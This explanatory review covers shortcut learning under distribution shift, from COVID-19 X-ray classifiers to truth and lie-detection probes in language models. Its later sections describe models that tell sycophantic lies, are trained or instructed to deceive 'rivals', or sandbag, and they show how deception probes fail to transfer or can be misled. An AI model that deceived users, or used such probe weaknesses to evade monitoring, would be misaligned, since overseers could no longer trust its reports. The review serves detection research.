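Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH and 408 positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific publications. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays.

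On new images from their own dataset, the networks had AUROCs above 0.99. On the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues report 0.76 for one set of networks and 0.70 for the other. They describe this as a loss of half the performance, which is roughly right when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing. Using the Spanish dataset did not prevent the drop, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region.

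In a 2021 account from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek describes the underlying problem as "worst-case confounding", in which the source of an image fully determines its label. Nobody can run the stability test across such sources, because each contains only one label. Training the network to hide the source doesn't work either, because it would also hide the disease. DeGrave and Janizek advise every institution to supply both positive and negative cases, as reported in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

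To find out which cues the classifiers used, DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. They then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in ways that fit the disease, but also changed the markers and image borders. The altered images reliably switched the classifiers' predictions. Because the signs of disease and the shortcuts had changed together, the switched predictions could not by themselves show which of the two the classifiers relied on.

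The researchers tested what the networks relied on by editing X-rays one feature at a time. When they put the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The opposite swap lowered the probability for the positive image only from 99.995% to 98.8%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the predicted probability from about one in 76,000 to just under 1%. These results show that the networks responded to markers and positioning, but because they come from individual images, they don't show how often those cues determined the prediction.

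Researchers can also look for cues in a dataset before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one suspected cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative cases, that cue is a shortcut in the dataset. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals assembled.

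A model with a much lower score may transfer better. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the training institution and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. Performance was stable, but at a fixed threshold the model detected only about half of the positive cases in every dataset.

### Why the score falls

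A drop between hospitals is weak evidence of a shortcut on its own, because at least three other things can cause it:

| Explanation | Example | Check that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A marker accompanies the disease only in the training hospital | Edit the marker, and compare the effect with random edits |
| Different patients | The new hospital sees milder cases | Compare patients matched for age, severity and type of X-ray |
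| Different labelling | One hospital counts possible pneumonia as pneumonia | Have the same doctors relabel a sample from both hospitals |
| Poorer images | An older scanner hides faint signs | Give doctors both sets, and degrade good images to match the poor ones |

Several of these apply to the pneumonia study. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays also counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

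Labelling can change a score even if the model ranks every patient perfectly. Suppose that a fifth of the X-rays labelled "pneumonia" actually show healthy lungs. The model ranks these no higher than other healthy lungs, so the measured AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In a hospital with correct labels, the same model scores 1. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) may contain an example of this effect. It tests two networks trained on NIH data, where software had extracted the labels from written reports. In Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label, one network's average AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.893. At Stanford, on a different set of findings, it fell from 0.857 to 0.824.

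To test whether labelling explained the drop in performance, DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish cases as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray. The drop remained, so patients who had a positive laboratory test but no visible disease did not explain it.

The mix of patients matters most for scores that depend on how common the disease is. When Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai network to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of its alarms were correct at Mount Sinai but only 1.4% at NIH. Pneumonia was so rare at NIH that the figure there would have been only about 2% even if the network had raised false alarms at the same rate in both hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the area under the precision-recall curve, a score based on the share of correct alarms, fell by up to 0.411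 on outside datasets, while AUROC fell less. The larger fall may partly reflect differences in how common the diseases were, since a rarer disease lowers the precision-recall score even if the model separates sick and healthy patients equally well.

A model can also still rank cases well at a new hospital but need a different decision threshold. One network in Chapagai and colleagues' study detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUROC for that finding at Stanford was still 0.83. Adjusting the threshold using local cases would recover many of the missed cases without changing any features.

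Developers can detect poor images with a tool such as the one in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which selects suspicious X-rays for people to review. They can also train a model at the new hospital. If it does no better than the imported one, the images or labels there may limit what any model can achieve. In the first table, the Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 when it moved to NIH, but the NIH network itself scored only 0.750 there, 0.033 more than the imported one. In the other direction, the NIH network lost only 0.055 at Mount Sinai but scored 0.107 less than the local network. The drop therefore overstated the imported model's disadvantage at NIH and understated it at Mount Sinai. This comparison is rough, since the hospitals supplied different amounts of data and a local model may use local shortcuts.

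A model's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model scored 0.76 on its original test patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer part of the pandemic. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio would not establish why the score fell in such cases, because it can flag even a genuinely causal feature when the patients change.

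### When the score stays the same

A model can score equally well at a second hospital by relying on a cue that works at both. Suppose hospitals use portable X-ray scanners for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients. A model that detects only the type of scanner would have an AUROC of 0.70 at every such hospital, so testing it at more of them would not reveal the problem. Its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, if it were tested only on patients with portable X-rays.

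The Spanish COVID-19 data contain a cue of this kind. The X-rays passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the positive images but 4.7% of the negative ones. A rule based only on this direction would have an AUROC of about 0.77, though DeGrave and colleagues do not calculate this figure. They found that networks could recognize the direction, and the patient's sex, in data from other hospitals. But the rule would have done worse than guessing on their other dataset, where front-to-back images were less common in the COVID-19 collection (26%) than in the NIH one (40%). Patient positioning differed in the same way in both datasets, so it may have raised the external scores. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

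Other shared cues come from medical practice, like the chest tubes in the earlier example of collapsed lungs. Scoring the model separately on patients with and without a tube would expose that cue, but someone has to suspect the tube and record which patients have one.

DeGrave and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding cues that nobody suspects. They used saliency maps to suggest cues and then tested the suggestions by editing images. Chapagai and colleagues found little support for using such maps to decide whether to trust an individual diagnosis. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and used this to try to predict which alarms were false. Adding this measure to the model's confidence did not meaningfully improve the predictions at any of the three sites, and for one network it made them worse in Hanoi. Strong evidence for a finding usually lies within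 the chest even when the finding is false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms lowered the share of false alarms by 6 to 14 percentage points.

### Removing demographic information

Age, sex and race can also act as shortcuts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. One of the methods was DANN, which they applied to hide demographic attributes instead of the domain.

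The researchers froze each network's features and trained a probe to predict the patient's demographic group from them. They also measured the fairness gap, the difference between groups in the rate at which the network missed disease. For age, the gap reached 30 percentage points. Networks whose features let the probe predict the group more accurately tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples they report. These correlations make it more plausible, though not certain, that the networks used demographic information.

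Within the Boston data, several methods reduced the fairness gaps with little loss of accuracy. Yang and colleagues then tested whether the improvement carried over to five outside datasets. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but fairness was much less consistent. Among 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gaps in Boston and those in the outside data was negative in five and weakly positive in three. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

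Moving a model to a new hospital can affect groups of patients differently. A network trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no disease had almost equal error rates for men and women. In Boston, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A network can therefore be fair at the first hospital and unfair at the second even if it didn't especially depend on sex at the first.

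Removing demographic information still helped on average. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network using only the Boston data. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps in new hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap. These averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far smaller than 42 comparisons could produce. They appear to come from counting computer-generated resamples as independent data, which greatly overstates the certainty.

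The result gives some support to marginal invariance across patient groups, but not to removing all information about those groups. Sex is a cause of some diseases, including breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would lose useful information. Yang and colleagues also found that fairer networks sometimes gave less accurate probabilities for some groups.

### Large pretrained medical models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, and either train a small classifier on its features or adjust the whole network. *nnFoundation* (2026) is some of the best evidence that this helps outside the laboratory that built the model. Partner institutions adapted its models, which are designed for three-dimensional scans, to their own data without giving the developers access to that data. The pretrained models outperformed models trained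 from scratch across these tests, by varying amounts and most clearly when there were few local examples. Because the partners trained on their own data, the results show that the features are a good starting point but don't show that a finished model can be moved to another hospital unchanged.

One pretrained model can be more accurate than another but less stable across datasets. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared two models on chest X-rays from two institutions. MedImageInsight was slightly more accurate on most tasks, but CXR-Foundation performed more consistently across the datasets.

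Different pretrained models represent the same X-rays differently. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models by finding the ten X-rays that each model represented as most similar to a given one. On average, two models had fewer than one of the ten in common. Their agreement depended more on the source dataset and the direction of the X-ray than on what the X-ray showed, so differences between hospitals still affect these representations.

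Models with low agreement could still carry similar diagnostic information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 4,096 unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear map from one model's representation to another's. Classifiers moved through this map kept 98.7% of their AUROC on average, so a hospital that replaces its foundation model may be able to keep its old classifier. Agreement between models was also not significantly associated with accuracy. Neither result shows whether a classifier relies on signs of disease or of the scanner.

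Training on several hospitals also seems to help, according to the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*. The review also reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, on outside data. But when the pooled hospitals have very different disease rates, recognizing the hospital helps the network predict disease, as the pneumonia study showed.

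### Named clinical concepts

Some models first predict named clinical signs, then make the diagnosis from those signs alone. For a skin lesion, the signs might include irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil. The two steps can differ in stability. The link between the signs and melanoma may hold across clinics even when a new camera makes the signs harder to recognize. A doctor could inspect the predicted signs to see which step had failed.

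In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues studied such signs in ordinary classifiers, which do not have to predict the signs first. They trained 48 networks to tell melanomas from moles, using three collections of images taken with different equipment. They then trained probes on a fourth collection, in which the signs were labeled, to find a direction for each sign in each network's representation. Finally, they calculated the TCAV score, which is the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a given diagnosis.

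After combining the scores for related signs, Schwinghammer and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.022 between image collections, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference for an individual network was 0.238. They conclude that what networks learn about the signs largely holds across datasets, even though diagnostic accuracy transfers poorly.

Part of this stability may come from the method. If the rest of the network after the chosen layer is linear, a step in a given direction changes the network's score by the same amount for every image, so the TCAV score is identical in every collection. Schwinghammer and colleagues chose a layer near the end of each network, where little processing remains. The three collections also had no labels for the signs, so nobody could check whether the networks still recognized them. A network could mistake a camera's blue tint for a bluish-white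 veil and keep the same sensitivity to the "veil" direction.

Chest X-rays provide better evidence that detailed clinical labels help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared a network trained on labels for whole images with one trained on annotations of individual lesions. Given at least 40% of the training data, the two networks did about equally well on new images from the original dataset. On an outside dataset, the network trained on lesion annotations was significantly better at detecting fractures and lung nodules or masses, even with a fifth as much training data. Both networks were tested on the same outside patients, images and labels, so differences in these between the datasets cannot alone explain why one did better.

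## Probes for truth in language models

Researchers also fit probes to language models, often for truth, which is a broader concept than a clinical sign. A model can write a false sentence while its activations encode that the sentence is false, so a dependable truth probe could help detect lies. Researchers test probes on new kinds of text to find out whether they measure truth or something that accompanies it.

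### Fitting a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simple procedure:

1. Collect short statements on one topic, half of them true, such as claims that a city is in a certain country.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations in one layer at the final full stop. This gives a vector x.
3. Average the vectors of the true statements (μ₊) and of the false ones (μ₋), and take the difference, θ = μ₊ − μ₋, as the truth direction.
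4. Score a new statement by θ·x. A higher score is a prediction that the statement is true.

In step 3, many researchers use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark found that logistic regression and difference-of-means probes were about equally accurate, but changing the activations along the difference of means had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true.

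A good score on more statements of the same kind shows only that the direction follows something that accompanies truth in those statements. That could be the probability of the text. For statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that Meta's Llama-2-70B assigned to the statement. When Marks and Tegmark inserted "not", the correlation became −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe that measured probability would do well on the plain statements but tend to get the negated ones wrong, much as a network that follows colour fails when the colours of the digits switch.

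Wording can also act as a cue. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted classifiers to the words and letter sequences in the statements, without using a language model. The table compares their accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's probes on two sizes of Llama 2, where guessing gives 50%:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
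| Cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 50% | 96% | 99% |

The wording classifier was right on 99% of new "larger than" statements, probably because such statements are usually true when they begin with a big number. That rule is wrong for "smaller than" statements, and the smaller model's probe did almost as badly on them. Fitting on both kinds of comparison makes the cue useless. Probes fitted this way transferred almost perfectly to Spanish vocabulary, where the wording classifier did no better than chance, so they relied on something more general than a pattern in the words.

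A general truth direction is also plausible given how language models learn. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so telling true from false helps predict what comes next. The model first memorized individual facts, and its activations later came to separate true from false statements along a line.

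### The Truthfulness Spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a much wider range of text, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about Frodo or Peter Pan) and ethical. They also built two datasets of lies.

For sycophantic lies, the model answered science and mathematics questions, then answered them again after being shown a supposed expert's answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from honest replies.

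Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted its true statements as "expectation-inverted" lies because the user then expects falsehoods.

| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional statements | Empirical statements | 0.99 |
| Statements of the five types | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
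| Sycophantic lies | Definitional statements | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Statements of the five types | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as good as the best single probe |

The other transfers among the five types also worked well. The results for expectation-inverted lies depend on the dataset's unusual labels. A probe that measured literal truth perfectly would score 0 on this dataset, and one that measured whether a statement meets the user's expectations would score 1. A score of about 0.55 fits neither description.

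The choice of label also affects what the jointly fitted probe can measure. The probe has to rank true statements above false ones in most domains, but below them when the user expects lies. A weighted sum of literal truth and prompt type cannot do this, because the prompt type adds the same amount to the score of every statement in its domain. To work across all the domains, the probe must use other information, such as a feature for honesty in context or several features that each work in some domains, so it does not measure literal truth.

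Part of the failure on sycophancy arises during post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes fitted on four of the five types of statement scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59.

### Failed transfer and general directions

Some researchers have concluded from failed transfer that models have several separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues object that a general direction may exist even if fitting on one domain does not find it. A small example shows how. Suppose the activations contain a general feature g and a local feature s, each with independent noise of variance 1, and their averages are:

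| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| g, true statements | 1 | 1 |
| g, false statements | −1 | −1 |
| s, true statements | 3 | −3 |
| s, false statements | −3 | 3 |
| AUROC of a probe fitted on A | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AUROC of a probe fitted on A and B | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The difference of means in domain A gives the local direction s three times the weight of the general direction g, because s separates the statements better there. In domain B, the contribution of s reverses and outweighs that of g. If the difference of means is computed over both domains together, s averages out and only g remains.

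Comparing the directions of two probes can also mislead. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test domain. Suppose a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10), and the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, but the cosine weighted by Σ is +0.98, because the activations hardly vary along the axis on which the probes disagree.

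The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was fitted in the test domain and is almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. This makes the 98% less surprising. The calculation also can't predict transfer in advance, because fitting the test-domain probe requires labels from that domain.

Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples from the domains used to fit it. Success on this test is limited evidence that the probe relies on stable features, because a combination of unstable features can happen to work in every one of those domains, as in the earlier counterexample to IRM. A harder test uses a dataset left out of the fitting. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that, for all five chat models tested, fitting on three datasets instead of one improved transfer to a left-out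 dataset. For Mistral-7B, the improvement was 42 percentage points on one left-out dataset and 33 on another. In the same paper, a probe fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, which has a very different format, while a probe refitted on HaluEval scored 0.99.

Ying and colleagues also found some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. They fitted a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions that worked across the domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% on a test about insider trading. After they removed the directions shared by all or several domains, they could still fit probes that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others.

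The general direction was easy to read from the activations but did not help steer the model towards correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations along most of the domain-specific directions raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones, by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The questions tested factual knowledge, which may have favoured the domain-specific directions.

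### Choosing which directions to use

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) treats transfer as a problem of choosing which part of the activations a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars trained probes to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B using role-playing scenarios, then tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They represented the activations with 100 principal components, the directions along which activations varied most in the role-playing data.

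Probes fitted on each new dataset using these 100 components scored at least 0.869, so the components contained the necessary information. To find out which ones transfer, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the new dataset. They used labels from the new dataset to make this choice, but the probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data.

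| Information available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The search needed only 8 to 15 components. As with last-layer retraining in image classifiers, the representation already held useful information, but the original classifier put its weight on other features. The components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the new data were not the best choice either, and they scored below chance on sandbagging. A component may separate the replies in both datasets but in opposite directions, in which case a weight fitted on the old data has the wrong sign for the new data.

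The method in the last row of the table used no data from the new domain. A language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs closed 78% of the gap on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. On the other insider-trading dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement. All these results come from one model and one source dataset.

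Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie does not make it transfer well to other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on conversations in which a prompt had told the model either to deceive or to be truthful. With the most data and access to the model's activations, the probes averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. Beyond about 560 conversations, more data kept improving performance on the original lies but usually made transfer slightly worse. The probes did no better than guessing on one new kind of lie, in which the model chose a different answer because the user had stated a harmful intention.

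The difficulty extends beyond small classifiers that read activations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recognize other models' lies. On new kinds of lies, these fine-tuned models barely beat models that were only prompted to make the same judgment, and larger prompted models often did better.

### Perfect aliasing

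Real datasets differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what a failed probe was measuring. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the possible labels are known exactly. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. Each question sets a new code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter alone does not identify the bit.

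| | Ally, bit 0 | Ally, bit 1 | Rival, bit 0 | Rival, bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model should be honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so fitting the probe to either label gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally conversations cannot show which label the probe measures.

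In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Replacing the true bit with the prescribed answer turns every positive into a negative and every negative into a positive. Each pair of a positive and a negative that the probe ranked correctly is now ranked wrongly, and the reverse, while ties, which count as half in the AUROC, remain ties. So, for the same probe,

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

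For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. The trial where the bit is 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.4 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 1/4 for truth and 3/4 for the prescribed answer.

These are some of the scores for the true bit in conversations with rivals, read from the last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on allies and rivals |
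|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same rewards, different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 as a measure of the truth, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the bit perfectly from the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.994 as a measure of the prescribed answer.

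An ally-fitted probe does not necessarily reverse under perfect aliasing. The Llama model in the third row gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and its probe still ranked the trials mostly by truth. The labels are consistent with both outcomes, and neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence predicted the outcome across all the models tested.

The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation also had more examples than the ally-fitted one, about 700 versus about 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. It does show that the bit was still readable. Fitting on both kinds requires known examples of deception, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have any.

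The game is simple, with one-letter answers. The prompt also states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was not detecting a copied word. But the models in this version deceived rivals only some of the time, so this version does not reproduce the main result.

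A model also may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe's direction changed the answers more, although it was a much worse measure of truth.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher comparing prompts or stages of training can fit a new probe for each or fit one probe and freeze it. Jayabahu tried both on one Llama-3.1-8B model with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on the ally conversations for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival conversations. One frozen probe, fitted with another version of the instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

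The gap was largest on a version where both probes were 100% accurate with allies. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes used the same activations, so this gap came entirely from the choice of probe. Someone who saw only the refitted probe's scores might conclude that this wording had reversed the model's representation of truth.

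Frozen probes can do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied directions fitted on prompts that state the bit to prompts where the model has to infer it, the score fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe can also follow the model's answer instead of the truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe that was fitted on the first turn of a conversation and then frozen. After the user spoke again, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

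Refitting the probe instead tests whether the information is still there. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, negating them, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They fitted new probes on each altered set and tested them on text of the same kind, so a poor score could not come from reusing a direction fitted to other text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on simple statements was at least 0.96 before the changes and fell as the text became less probable to the model.

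The decline occurred in all four model families, and even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Haller and colleagues conclude that knowledge in these models depends on superficial resemblance to the training data. But typos and odd word order can also make a statement harder to understand, so some of the loss may occur before the model retrieves any knowledge. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), however, found that changing the register, or level of formality, of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and a change of source disrupted the truth probes.

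### Probes on role-play text

A language model can play a character who believes false things, such as a flat-earther, so researchers must decide whose beliefs a probe should measure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant, because a false answer can harm a user whether or not it fits the character. A probe for literal truth should therefore do well on the paper's tests, but it would score close to 0 on Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies.

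They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered about 100 questions for each of 15 characters, once as the character and once as the default assistant. They ran two tests on eight published probes and a version of one of them adapted to chat. In the first test (first column below), each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt alone. In the second test (second column), both the true and the false answer follow the character's prompt, which removes that cue.

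Three further tests set truth against another cue:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's reply is either "(13)" or "[11]".

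These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Data used to fit the probe | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
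| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
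| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 once both answers followed the same prompt. Its fitting data came from prompts that told the model to be either honest or deceptive, so the instruction correlated with the label, as in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. The score of the probe fitted on true and false replies to identical prompts, where the prompt could not reveal the label, hardly changed.

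Every earlier probe did worse than chance on compliance except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", whose scores are reversed on some of the other tests. These tests show which cue dominates when two conflict, as do the images that combine one animal's shape with another's texture. A probe that scores 0.07 may still carry information about truth, but something else outweighs it. In the example with brackets, the stronger cue could be compliance or a reaction to the brackets themselves.

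Von Klinski and colleagues fitted their own probe on plain statements, negated statements, and questions with an instruction always to give the wrong answer. In this last group, true answers are improbable and break the instruction, which separates truth from both likelihood and compliance. The probe's perfect scores on those two tests are therefore expected from this design. The role-play result is more informative because the fitting data contained no role-played characters. The probe also scored at least 0.900 on role-play in two Gemma models, in both versions of the test.

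A probe can pass all three cue tests and still fail on role-play. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had nearly perfect scores on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other misleading cues are still undiscovered, and acknowledge that their own probe may fail because of them.

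## Dictionary features in new kinds of data

A truth probe starts from a concept that researchers have already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a network's activations into thousands or millions of features without using labels, and researchers then work out what each feature represents. They choose its name by guessing from examples, and new kinds of data can show whether the guess was right.

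### How a feature gets its name

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released that year. For each token (a word or part of a word), they took the vector of activations x halfway through the model. The SAE processes it in two steps:

1. The encoder gives each feature a strength, fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·x + cᵢ). Most strengths are 0.
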